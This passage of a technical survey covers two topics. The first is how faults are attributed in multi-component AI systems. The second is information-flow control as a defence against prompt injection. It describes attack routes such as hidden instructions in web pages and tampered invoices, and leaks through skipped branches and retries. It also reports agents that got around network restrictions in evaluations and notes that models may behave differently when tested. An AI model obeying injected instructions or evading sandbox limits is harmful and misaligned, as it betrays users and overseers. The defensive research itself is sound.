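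A graph with few arrows reduces this problem. In CAR, every step is an ancestor of every later step, because the model always receives the full history. In the illustrated-answer system, caption y1 comes before image z3 in the log but is not its ancestor. If z3 is gruesome, rerunning everything after y1 would probably produce a better z3 and make y1 look responsible. An analyst who follows the graph would rerun only the descendants of y1, leaving z3 unchanged.

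The rule is awkward for compound systems, many of which end with a checker. If the checker's verdicts vary from run to run, redrawing the verdict will sometimes block a bad image, which makes the checker the latest step with an effect even if the diffusion model made the image. The checker was the last chance to prevent the harm, but the developer would presumably want to know about the diffusion model too. The answer can also depend on the number of reruns. With enough of them, even a late step will have an effect distinguishable from zero if redrawing it prevents the failure 1% of the time.

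Redrawing also can't find a fault that occurs every time. If the agent always obeyed malicious messages, redrawing a step would never change the outcome. An analyst would have to use one of CAR's other operations, such as editing the message out of the history.

Shah validated CAR on small artificial models with a known cause. In a three-step model where the middle step determined the outcome, CAR identified that step and found no significant effect from redrawing the step after it. These tests show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how well it works on real agents. CAR also excludes tools with side effects, and its demonstrations use simulated tools. This seriously limits its use for safety, because refunds, payments and emails are among the actions most worth investigating, and every rerun would repeat them. A developer could simulate these tools,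 but the results would then depend on how realistic the simulations were.

Even without side effects, a rerun may not start from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each with a fixed program in place of a language model. Runs from restored copies of the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed, and saving it removed every difference. In a causal graph, that position would be a missing parent, like the shared random seed in the earlier example of three images.

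None of the differences changed a run's final score, so they may not matter for attribution. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this with a language model. They also report that none of the intervention methods they examined had a measured rate of agreement between original and restored runs. Even CAR, which is designed to measure how often replayed actions match, has no published figure. Models that behave differently when tested could cause further differences.

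### When two faults cause harm only together

Suppose a gruesome image reaches the user only if the diffusion model makes one and the checker approves it. When redrawn, the diffusion model makes a gruesome image 30% of the time, and the checker approves 30% of gruesome images. The probability of harm depends on which outputs from the failed run the analyst keeps:

| Kept from the failed run | Probability of harm |
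|---|---|
| image and verdict | 1 |
| image only | 0.3 |
| verdict only | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

Redrawing both the image and the checker's verdict lowers the probability of harm from 1 to 0.09, a drop of 0.91. Redrawing the image lowers it by 0.7 if the analyst keeps the original verdict, but by only 0.21 if the analyst redraws the verdict too. The checker's effect is likewise 0.7 if the analyst keeps the image and 0.21 otherwise. Adding the two larger effects gives 1.4, which counts some of the harm twice, while adding the two smaller ones gives 0.42, which leaves out more than half of the total drop. If each component failed 1% of the time instead of 30%, its effect would be 0.99 with the other component's output kept and about 0.01 with it redrawn.

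The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages a component's effect over every order in which the analyst could fix the recorded outputs one by one. With two components there are two orders, so each component's value is (0.7 + 0.21)/2 = 0.455, and the two values add up to 0.91. Shah planted a failure with the same total in an artificial three-step model. CAR estimated values of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about zero for the third.

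CAR's single-step method handles this case badly. Resampling the image also resamples the verdict, so the effects are 0.91 for the image and 0.7 for the verdict. The rule about the latest step then attributes the failure only to the checker.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the probability of harm for every combination of kept and redrawn steps. A run of 20 steps has more than a million combinations, so CAR samples random orders within a fixed budget. Some combinations also make little sense, such as keeping the action "refund order 17" while redrawing the lookup, which could now return a different order. Two components with equal shares of blame may not both need repair. In the example, halving either failure rate would halve the harm, so the developer can choose whichever repair is easier.

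### Checking what should stay the same

All these calculations require someone to define a bad outcome. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) instead looks for components whose outputs change when they shouldn't. The developer specifies metamorphic relations, which are relationships that should hold between a component's outputs before and after a known change to its input, so no one needs to label the correct answer. For example, adding fog to a photograph of a railway shouldn't make an object detector find signals that it didn't find in the original.

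They tested SETA on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. An object detector finds signs, signals and other objects in an image, and can pass some of them to five classifiers, one of which reads speed limits. The detector has to satisfy four relations when the image changes:

- It finds no objects that were absent from its original results.
- The boxes around the remaining objects overlap the original boxes by more than 90%.
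- The remaining objects keep their labels.
- The detector calls no classifier that it did not call before.

A classifier satisfies its relation if its label stays the same. A test counts as a system failure if any component breaks a relation. The failure-contribution score of component i is then

FC_i = (failed tests in which component i broke a relation) / (all failed tests)

If the detector broke a relation in 80 of 100 failed tests and a classifier in 40, their scores would be 0.8 and 0.4. SETA divides each score by the sum of all the scores, which gives the detector two thirds of the blame and the classifier one third.

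In the railway tests, the detector had the highest score under all ten reported alterations. With fog, for example, it scored 0.45, while the speed-sign classifier scored 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. The paper presents these scores as shares of blame, but shares should add up to 1, and the totals range from about 0.10 for one kind of noise to 1.05 for changes in brightness. The scores may be error rates, since the paper describes them as showing each model's erroneous predictions.

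SETA's scores measure correlation, because the tests altered only the input images and never replaced one component's output while keeping the rest of the run fixed. Suppose fog makes the detector place its box slightly off a speed sign, and the classifier then misreads the sign. SETA counts a fault against both. To find out whether the detector caused the misreading, an analyst could give the classifier the correct box in the same foggy image. If the classifier then read the sign correctly, the misplaced box caused the error. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the dependencies in their traces may not be causal.

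The scoring can even attribute a failure to the wrong component. If fog completely hides a speed sign, the detector breaks none of the four relations, because its remaining results are still a subset of the original ones. But the speed-sign classifier ran only on the clear image, and if the test counts as a failure, SETA's algorithm counts that difference as the classifier's fault. For a railway vehicle, a missed speed sign is surely one of the detector's most dangerous errors.

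SETA was also tested on three image classifiers with known accuracy. Its estimates were 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points too high, as expected, because a model that gives the same wrong label before and after an alteration appears reliable. SETA identified the wrong model as the least accurate, though the two weakest differed by only 0.16 points. The three models worked independently, so the test could not show whether SETA handles errors that pass from one component to another.

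### Attribution from the log

Most research on attribution uses only the log of a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which has 184 logs from 127 systems of language-model agents. For each log, experts agreed on the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In 2025, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

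Step accuracy requires identifying the exact step that caused the failure, while agent accuracy requires identifying only the agent that took it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls agent accuracy the coarser measure, because one agent may act many times in a run. But agent accuracy is often more relevant for a compound system with fixed components, because the developer mainly needs to know which component to repair.

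Newer methods first turn the log into a graph:

- CHIEF, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, developed, divides a run into subtasks and draws arrows where one step uses another's data. A language model writes a test of success for each subtask. CHIEF then works backwards from the failure to find the steps that fail these tests, and sets aside errors that came from earlier steps or that the agents later corrected.
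- DeFA, from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, connects each tool request to its result, each delegated task to its execution, and each piece of information to the steps that used it. It then builds a second graph of how suspected errors spread. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, another misread it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA followed the arrows back and correctly blamed step 16.
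- DCFA draws an arrow only if a language model judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier step was enough to bring it about. It then searches along the arrows for the step whose correction would most improve the answer.

Deng and colleagues' comparison is the fairest because they ran all eight methods on the same three language models. Each range below covers the results from all three.

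| Method | Step accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| reads the whole log at once | 14.7–17.9% | 62.0–62.5% |
| reads the log step by step | 22.3–27.2% | 41.3–46.7% |
| repeatedly chooses half of the log | 31.5–37.5% | 54.9–64.1% |
| ErrorProbe, which traces back from symptoms | 36.4–43.5% | 57.6–59.8% |
| CockpitHAT, which uses a dependency graph | 38.6–42.9% | 56.5–63.6% |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7% | 68.5–72.3% |

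CockpitHAT's best result was 42.9%, slightly below ErrorProbe, so using a graph does not guarantee better results. DeFA beats the next-best method on every model, by 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points for identifying steps and 6.0 to 8.7 for identifying agents. Simply reading the whole log at once identifies the right agent more than 60% of the time.

Log length makes a large difference to step accuracy. Of the 184 logs, 126 come from automatically generated systems and average 8.7 steps, while 58 come from hand-built systems and average 51.6. The next table gives step accuracy on each group. The methods used different language models, and some received the correct answer to the task, so small differences between methods mean little.

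| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| ECHO, which reads the log | 28.8% | 28.1% |
| FAMAS, which reruns the system | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| CHIEF | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| DCFA, with the best model for each group | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents another graph method, EMFA. The graph methods perform far better than the others on short logs. On long logs, where help is most needed, FAMAS has the best result. It repeats the task many times and looks for steps associated with failure, and it used about 432,000 tokens per long log, nearly eight times as many as CHIEF. DeFA's accuracy fell to 17.2% on logs of 33 steps or more.

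Although the graph methods are described in causal language, none of them reruns the system to test a cause. A language model reads the log and judges what would have happened if a step had been different. For example, *CoLFA* (2026) prompts the model to assess how correcting an action "would have affected the final outcome". The experts who labelled Who&When also relied on judgement without rerunning the system, so a high score means that a method agrees with the experts' judgement.

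Which component is blamed also depends on how the decisive error is defined. If a diffusion model makes a gruesome image and a checker approves it, the benchmark's rule treats the image as the decisive error because it is the earliest step whose correction would help. Under Shah's rule, the decisive error is the checker's approval. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* instead looks for the earliest deviation that led to the failure, which may come before the decisive error.

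A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has labels based on interventions. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. On 300 of these, DeFA found the right step up to 80.3% of the time, compared with 68.3% to 71.7% for reading the whole log at once. The graph method's advantage was therefore much smaller than on the original benchmark. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The files can also reveal where the errors are, and *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data that did so.

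### Repairing the failed run

If a method has found the step that caused a failure, correcting that step should make the run succeed. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests this for each step before the last. A language model proposes up to three small corrections to the step. CausalFlow then reruns the later steps where it can, and otherwise has a model predict the outcome. It counts the step as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success.

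CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The table compares CausalFlow with two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own answer.

| Task | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| school maths | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| programming | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| difficult web questions | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| medical browsing | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

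Each percentage is a share of that method's own failures, which makes CausalFlow look better on maths than it was. CausalFlow requires agents to record their steps in a fixed format, which lowered their initial accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%. Its repairs brought accuracy back to 88.1%, while Self-Reflection finished at 90.2%. On programming, where CausalFlow could run the corrected code, Self-Refine repaired almost twice as large a share of failures but rewrote more of the code.

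For the web and medical tasks, a model judged whether each repair had worked. The team checked 30 repairs from each, found that some had not worked, and lowered the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%.

A bigger concern is that the model proposing corrections had access to the right answer. The prompt prohibited using the answer directly, but removing it lowered the result on the web questions by 21 percentage points. If that figure refers to the same runs, hardly any repairs would remain. A model given the answer can work it into almost any step, so a successful correction is weak evidence that the original step caused the failure. CAR avoids this problem by drawing each new action from the same model with the same information.

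### How much the graph contributes

CausalFlow treats a run as a chain in which each step depends on all earlier steps, so its repairs are evidence that interventions help, but not that a branching graph does. The best evidence about graphs comes from ablations, which remove part of a method and measure how much worse it performs.

Deng and colleagues removed both of DeFA's graphs and kept the rest of the procedure. Step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 36.4%, or from about 97 correct logs to 67. Accuracy without the graphs was still far above the 2025 figure of 14.2%, so more than half of the progress since then seems to come from better language models and other parts of the method, such as dividing long logs into segments.

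In another test, they kept the same candidate steps but removed the arrows showing how errors spread, along with the written explanation attached to each arrow. Accuracy fell to 40.2%. This is the strongest sign that information about connections helps, but much of the drop may have come from losing the explanations. Giving the final model the same explanations without the arrows, or with the arrows scrambled, would help separate the effect of the arrows from that of the explanations.

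In the CHIEF ablation, adding only the graph to a simple prompt raised step accuracy from 13.5% to 24.6% on short logs and from 5.2% to 19.0% on long ones. The full method reached 52.0% and 29.3%, so most of the improvement on short logs came with the other parts. On long logs, however, the graph alone lowered agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the dense structure overloaded the model. They did not test the other parts without the graph, so it is unclear how much those parts depend on it.

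DCFA's main ablation removes the local search but keeps the graph, so it does not test the graph's contribution. The closest available test is a comparison with ECHO, which makes the same number of passes over the full log. Without its local search, DCFA beat ECHO by 10.6 percentage points on short logs but by only 0.6 on long ones, which is less than one log out of 58.

When Liao and colleagues replaced EMFA's graph-based choice of suspects with a direct choice by a language model, step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 29.4% on short logs and from 32.8% to 19.0% on long ones. But data dependencies alone don't explain EMFA's whole advantage, because part of it comes from a separate search for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Removing only that search lowered accuracy on short logs to 33.3%.

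In all four methods, a language model infers the graph from the log and can make mistakes. Wang, Wu and colleagues warn that invented arrows may lead to a wrong diagnosis. Different models also draw different graphs of the same runs. In the DCFA experiments, the average number of arrows for a long log ranged from 46 to 69, depending on the model. For the run with the missing character, the graph from GPT-5 pointed to step 12 straight away, while the one from Gemini 2.5 Pro first pointed to step 9.

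The developer of a compound system with a fixed design already knows the intended connections and wouldn't need to infer them. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well attribution would work with an accurate graph. SETA uses the system's real connections, but its published tests altered only the input images. CAR intervenes on individual steps, but lets every step depend on the whole history. An obvious next experiment would be to resample one component's output in a system with a known graph, rerun only its descendants, and check the result against planted faults.

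## Tracing untrusted and secret data through the graph

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model receives the user's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text, so it may obey the hidden instructions as if they came from the user.

Developers can train models to resist malicious instructions or filter them out of the inputs, but Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that these defences work only some of the time and offer no guarantees. Information-flow control marks data by where they came from and limits what the system may do with anything computed from them, so it doesn't need to recognise malicious text.

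Tracing starts with reachability. A source, where data enter the system, can influence a sink, where the system acts on the world or releases data, only if a path along the arrows leads from the source to the sink. In the illustrated-answer system, the sink is publication. The graph so far ends at the verdict v, so it needs a tenth node for publication, which receives the three images and the verdict. Six paths lead from the web page w to this node. Each passes through one of the three captions and its image, then goes either directly to publication or through the checker. Anyone who can edit the page may therefore influence what the system publishes.

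### Labelling the illustrated answer

With many sources and sinks, tracing paths by hand is slow. An algorithm can cover them all in one pass:

1. Give each source a label, such as "trusted" for the user's request and "untrusted" for anything from the open web.
2. Visit the nodes in topological order, and give each one the strictest label among its parents. If the node is itself a source, include its own label too.
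3. At each sink, compare the label with the policy, and block the action if the label is too strict.

For the illustrated answer, the pass gives these labels:

| Node | Labels of its parents | Its label |
|---|---|---|
| x, the request | none | trusted |
| w, the web page | trusted | untrusted, because it comes from the web |
| y1, y2, y3, the captions | trusted and untrusted | untrusted |
| z1, z2, z3, the images | untrusted | untrusted |
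| v, the verdict | trusted and untrusted | untrusted |
| the publishing step | untrusted | untrusted |

If the policy allows only trusted data to influence publication, the system can never publish anything. If the search tool instead used an encyclopedia that only the company's editors could change, every node would be trusted.

The labels are conservative. Nobody can reliably tell from a caption whether the language model used the page, so the caption gets the stricter label.

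The same pass works for secrets, with the labels "public" and "secret". Labels can also list who may read a piece of data, as Costa and colleagues describe. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. For trust, a label can list everyone who might have written the data, so the summary's label lists everyone who might have written either document.

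One component can be both a source and a sink. The search tool brings in untrusted pages and sends the user's query to an outside company. If the query mentions the user's illness, a secrecy policy may have to block the search.

### Where the checks must stand

To protect publication without blocking it, a designer must check a set of nodes that includes at least one node on every path from the page to the publishing step. Graph theorists call such a set a cut. The page is a cut by itself. The three captions also form a cut, as do the three images or a mixture such as y1, z2 and z3. Checking only two captions leaves the path through the third unchecked.

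The checker is not a cut, because the images also have their own arrows to the publishing step. A publishing program that ignored the verdict would still have the images. The designer can fix this by sending the images through the checker, which releases only some of them to the publishing step. Every path then passes through v, so one check can cover them all.

Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. A cut covers only the paths in the graph, so an undeclared flow can bypass it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions by sending requests through a shared service for software packages.

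A cut shows where checks have to go, but not whether they will work there. A check on the page has to recognise hidden instructions in ordinary prose, while a check on the images can look for unwanted content directly.

### Data that decide which step runs

The system publishes or withholds the images depending on the verdict. Someone who controlled only the verdict could not alter an image, but could release one that the checker should have blocked.

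Data can also leak through a decision. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that emails the word "rich!" to an outsider if a customer's bank balance exceeds a threshold. The email doesn't contain the balance, but its arrival reveals that it is above the threshold. A system that labelled only the email's text would let the email through.

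Attackers can exploit both routes. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves an invoice for a user to pay. An instruction hidden in the invoice might make the agent take steps the user never wanted. Or the invoice might contain the attacker's account number, so the agent follows the steps the user intended but pays the wrong person.

A tool call therefore needs one label for the decision to make it and one for each argument. Separate labels allow more precise policies, such as one that lets an agent include web material in the text of a message but requires that only trusted data influenced the decision to send it and the choice of recipient. For the same reason, *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for controlling information in teams of agents, treats untrusted content that reaches a planner or router as a separate risk.

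The label for decisions is called the program-counter label, after the part of a processor that tracks the next instruction. When a program reaches a condition, this label becomes at least as strict as the labels on the data in the condition, and every step inside the branch inherits it. In a graph, drawing an arrow from the condition to each step it controls has the same effect, and the labelling algorithm needs no other change.

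Steps that don't run can leak information too. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and resets it only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the reset never runs, so a system that raises labels only when a step runs leaves the variable public. An email that depends on this variable then reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found a slightly longer version of this leak in CaMeL, a well-known design for protecting agents from prompt injection.

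### Planning before reading: CaMeL and SPA

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted data away from its planning model. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, this model turns the user's request into a Python program that fixes which tools the agent will use. A separate, quarantined model processes outside data but can't change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and a policy for each tool uses this record to allow or block calls.

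Because the planning model never receives the tools' output, instructions hidden in that output can't change the plan. Protecting the data that pass through the plan is harder, because it requires correct and complete policies for every tool and an interpreter that tracks every flow. CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter tracks every flow. Besides the leak through skipped steps, Garby and colleagues point to an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter that retries failed programs. Each attempt can reveal one bit, which is whether a policy blocked it, and repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret.

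Most measurements of how much such defences hinder an agent use *AgentDojo*, a benchmark with 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, and 629 security tests. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, found that CaMeL stopped every attack, but lowered the share of completed tasks from 73% to 48% with GPT-4o-mini and from 79% to 53% with GPT-4o. It also took about nine times as long as an undefended agent. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, it completed none, while undefended agents completed about half. A fixed plan works poorly for tasks in which the agent has to find out what to do next.

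SPA, by Girrens and Wang, also plans before reading anything, but it checks the labels on the whole plan before any tool runs. The planning model writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of step, including tool calls, conditions and loops. The checker goes through the plan in order, much like the algorithm above, with a program-counter label for conditions and loops, and it checks both branches of every condition. Values created inside a branch can't be used outside it, which rules out the leak through skipped steps. If a tool call would break a policy, SPA rejects the plan and doesn't try again, because the planning model could learn from repeated attempts how to get past the checker.

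SPA also keeps labels on data it stores between requests. An account number from Monday's invoice is still labelled untrusted on Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The planning model sees only a description of the stored data.

These protections depend on the user's request being trustworthy and on the developer setting the labels and tool policies correctly. They don't cover side channels, such as the time a step takes. In tests with the small model GPT-5.4-nano, turning on the label checks lowered the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version of the benchmark that splits each task into several requests, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The checks rejected about half of the plans in the single-request tests, usually because the plan used outside data in an action that required trusted data.

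The labels stopped very few attacks because SPA's fixed plans had already blocked nearly all of them. Attackers succeeded in four of 949 runs with the label checks off, and in none with the checks on. Garby and colleagues explain that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tasks need a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so these attacks fail even without labels. The benchmark may understate the value of labels, since most of its attacks plant instructions instead of replacing a value such as an account number.

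Labels seem to matter more when an agent doesn't fix its plan in advance. Wang, Li and Tian's own defence, AuthGraph, checks which source each argument came from. For example, it accepts a flight code only from the flight search, so a code planted in a hotel listing fails the check. Removing this check raised the attackers' success rate from 1% to 18%. With the check in place, AuthGraph running on GPT-4o completed 76% of tasks, only 3 percentage points fewer than an undefended agent. It can't offer a firm guarantee, however, because it relies on language models for some of its judgements.

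### Planning while reading: FIDES

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model see some results before it chooses the next step. An ordinary agent adds every tool result to its conversation, so one untrusted email makes all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES instead stores the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or to an isolated language model without tools.

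Suppose a user asks for three emails to be summarised and the summary sent to a colleague. The planning model fetches the emails, has the isolated model summarise them, and sends the summary, without receiving the text of the emails or the summary. The decision to send the message therefore stays trusted, even though the message contains untrusted text.

The formal guarantee for secrets, called explicit secrecy, is that for any given sequence of tool calls, secret data can't affect what the tools write to public places. An observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes, as with the "rich!" email. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially prevent an agent from writing anything public after reading a secret. The proof treats the language model as deterministic, and the guarantee also depends on correct labels and trustworthy user messages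 and tool descriptions.

Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks in AgentDojo when FIDES enforced its policies. The benchmark's automatic scoring recorded three successes, which they judged to be errors or actions that the policy allowed. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed an average of 50.0% of tasks across the four task groups, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary agent without checks. The ordinary agent completed only 41.9% when it had to obey the policies, so hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss. A stronger reasoning model, o1, recovered more, partly because it used the variables better.

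On travel tasks, however, the ordinary agent with checks completed 73% and FIDES only 41%. The policies allow many travel tools to use untrusted data, so hiding it had little benefit and made the tasks harder for GPT-4o.

### A proof for every program: the LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues' LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for building agents. Every value and every conversation with a language model has a label. A program can read untrusted data in a separate conversation and then discard that conversation, so developers can choose how to isolate data instead of relying on one fixed design.

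The main theorem, which the proof checker Lean has verified, covers every program in the language, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. If the inputs to two runs look the same to an observer who can see only trusted data, and both programs always finish, then what this observer sees has exactly the same probability distribution in both runs. An attacker who changes only the untrusted inputs therefore can't influence the trusted results.

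Programs that may fail to finish can leak a little. Suppose the two runs fail to finish with probabilities d1 and d2, and finish with a result that looks like r to the observer with probabilities p1(r) and p2(r). Then

½ × the sum, over all results r, of |p1(r) − p2(r)| ≤ (d1 + d2)/2

The probability of any result, or group of results, therefore differs between the two cases by at most the larger of d1 and d2. If the failure probabilities are 2% and 4%, the difference is at most 4 percentage points.

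The theorem holds however the language model behaves, as long as the developer labels the sources correctly and puts checks at the sinks. It has a deliberate exception called endorsement, which lets a program mark untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement can't expose secrets, but the protection against untrusted influence no longer applies to the endorsed data.

Their test agent completed between 64.6% and 75.0% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, depending on the language model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The next table compares this with the other designs. The rows use different language models, and the banking figures come from only 16 tasks, each run three times, so readers can't use the table to rank the designs.

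| Design | Tasks | Completed with label checks off | Completed with label checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | banking | 66.7–70.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | average of four groups | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| SPA | all groups, single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA | all groups, several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| LLMbda agent, with endorsement | banking | not tested | 64.6–75.0% |
| LLMbda agent, without endorsement | banking | not tested | 54.2–62.5% |

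The LLMbda agent gets better results partly because its planning model is allowed to make an exception and endorse a file's contents as trusted. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, which is impossible without this exception if payments require trusted data. The planning model decides what to endorse before it reads any outside data, but the language doesn't stop it from endorsing too much.

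### Label creep

In all these designs, labels can only get stricter as data move through the system, unless someone makes an exception. A few sources with strict labels can eventually restrict almost everything, a problem known as label creep. The illustrated answer is an extreme case, since one untrusted page is enough to block publication.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a better arrangement of agents could reduce the problem, using a simulator without language models. Each task was a random acyclic graph of tool calls, which the simulator divided among several agents. Some calls introduced a strict label. An agent that received labelled data kept the label for the rest of the task and passed it on whenever it sent data to another agent.

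The main experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each and measured "utility loss" as the share of calls that introduced the strict label or ran under it. This share is only a rough proxy, because a strict label doesn't always block a call. For example, a bank's own payment system may be allowed to receive a secret account number.

Across nine arrangements of five agents, the correlation between utility loss and density, the share of possible links between agents that exist, was −0.96. The links are channels that agents may use, and having more of them reduced the spread of labels, whereas extra arrows in a data-flow graph increase it. If two agents have no direct link, their messages go through others. An intermediary that has already handled secret data adds its label to everything it forwards, so even a harmless message arrives marked as secret.

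The rank correlation covers only nine arrangements, and the effect was modest. When four of the 20 calls introduced the strict label, an arrangement with a central hub lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal one, and a ring lost about 3 points more. The four labelled calls alone account for a 20% loss in every arrangement.

Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the loss, because each one handled less labelled data. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped as well. But adding agents can quickly increase the number of links to monitor. If every agent is linked to every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190.

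Even the ideal arrangement, in which data always went straight to the agent that needed them, had losses. Gregory and colleagues conclude that layout alone can't prevent label creep and systems also need safe ways to relax labels.

### Relaxing labels safely

The least risky approach is to remove inputs that a step doesn't need. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work that identifies which inputs affected a model's response, then regenerates the response from those inputs alone. If caption y3 didn't use the web page w, the system could regenerate it from the request x and drop the arrow from w to y3, so the new caption would be trusted. Publication would keep the same label because it would still depend on the other two captions.

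A developer can also limit how much information passes from untrusted data to later calls. In the illustrated answer, an isolated model could read the page and choose which of eight stages of an eruption the pictures should begin with. That choice carries at most three bits, too little for a hidden instruction. A separate call could then write the captions from the request and this choice. The choice would be a cut between the page and the captions, and the developer could decide to treat it as trusted.

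FIDES can record such limits in its labels, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but not free text. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it. Even a yes-or-no answer can do a lot of damage. If a single "yes" makes the agent pay a bill, an attacker who controls the answer can trigger the payment.

Some tasks require exceptions. Endorsement makes untrusted data trusted for some purpose, and declassification allows the release of a secret. A language model that reads the suspicious data is a poor choice to authorise either, because the data could manipulate its decision. In SafeFlow, a model can point out relevant evidence but can't approve a release by itself. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents with restricted permissions, uses classifiers' judgements to block an action or refer it to someone else,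 but never to allow it.

People can approve exceptions instead, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire approvers and that attackers can deceive them. Planning around the labels may help by reducing how many approvals the agent needs. Signed documents can also support a decision, although *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a signature proves where a document came from, not that it is safe to follow.

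The same paper suggests research on more precise labels. Researchers could measure how much information each input contributes to an output. They could also remove or change an input and see how the model's actions change, much like the interventions used to explain failures, or they might trace influence inside the model. These methods would probably produce estimates, so a system that relied on them would lose some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

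### Authorised actions can still be wrong

Even perfect labels only limit who can influence an action. In both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent, the user asked it to read a file and pay as the file instructed, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the file and did what the user had asked. Blocking all payments based on files would have prevented the attacks, but it would also have prevented the agent from completing the user's task. Garby and colleagues report that the same case came up in CaMeL's evaluation.

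FIDES has a similar limit. An email could cause the isolated model to write an empty or misleading summary, and the planning model would send it to the right person without detecting the problem. AuthGraph would accept a false flight code if the attacker had tampered with the flight search itself, because the code would come from the approved source.

The policy may also be wrong. A system can perfectly enforce a rule that lets the agent send medical records to the wrong department. Users express what they want in ordinary language, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a formal policy captures it.

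Mistakes can also happen without an attacker. If the illustrated-answer system used only the company's own encyclopedia, all its data would be labelled trusted and the checks would allow publication. The language model could still misread the article and describe the volcano incorrectly.

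## Why components that are safe separately can be unsafe together

Components can cause harm in combination even when each behaves as intended. The error budget described earlier leaves out this kind of harm, so it only partly justifies what developers would like to do, which is to test each component once and conclude that any system built from safe components is safe.

### Guarantees that depend on conditions

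Assume-guarantee reasoning is a rigorous way to draw conclusions about a system from its components. Each component has a contract that states an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs if the assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds only amounts within the authorised limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can refund too much without breaking its contract.

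In an acyclic graph, an analyst can go through the nodes in topological order and check that the parents' guarantees together imply each node's assumption. The illustrated-answer system might have these contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| search tool | the request comes from the user | the page contains no hidden instructions |
| language model | the page contains no hidden instructions | each caption describes a harmless scene |
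| diffusion model | the caption describes a harmless scene | the image is harmless |

If all three contracts hold, every image is harmless, but the answer as a whole may not be. For example, pictures of a person on a ladder, an open smoke alarm, and a battery on a table could, in sequence, show how to disable the alarm. The language model writes each caption in a separate call, so no component before the checker receives all three parts of the answer. The checker's contract therefore has to cover the sequence as well as the individual images.

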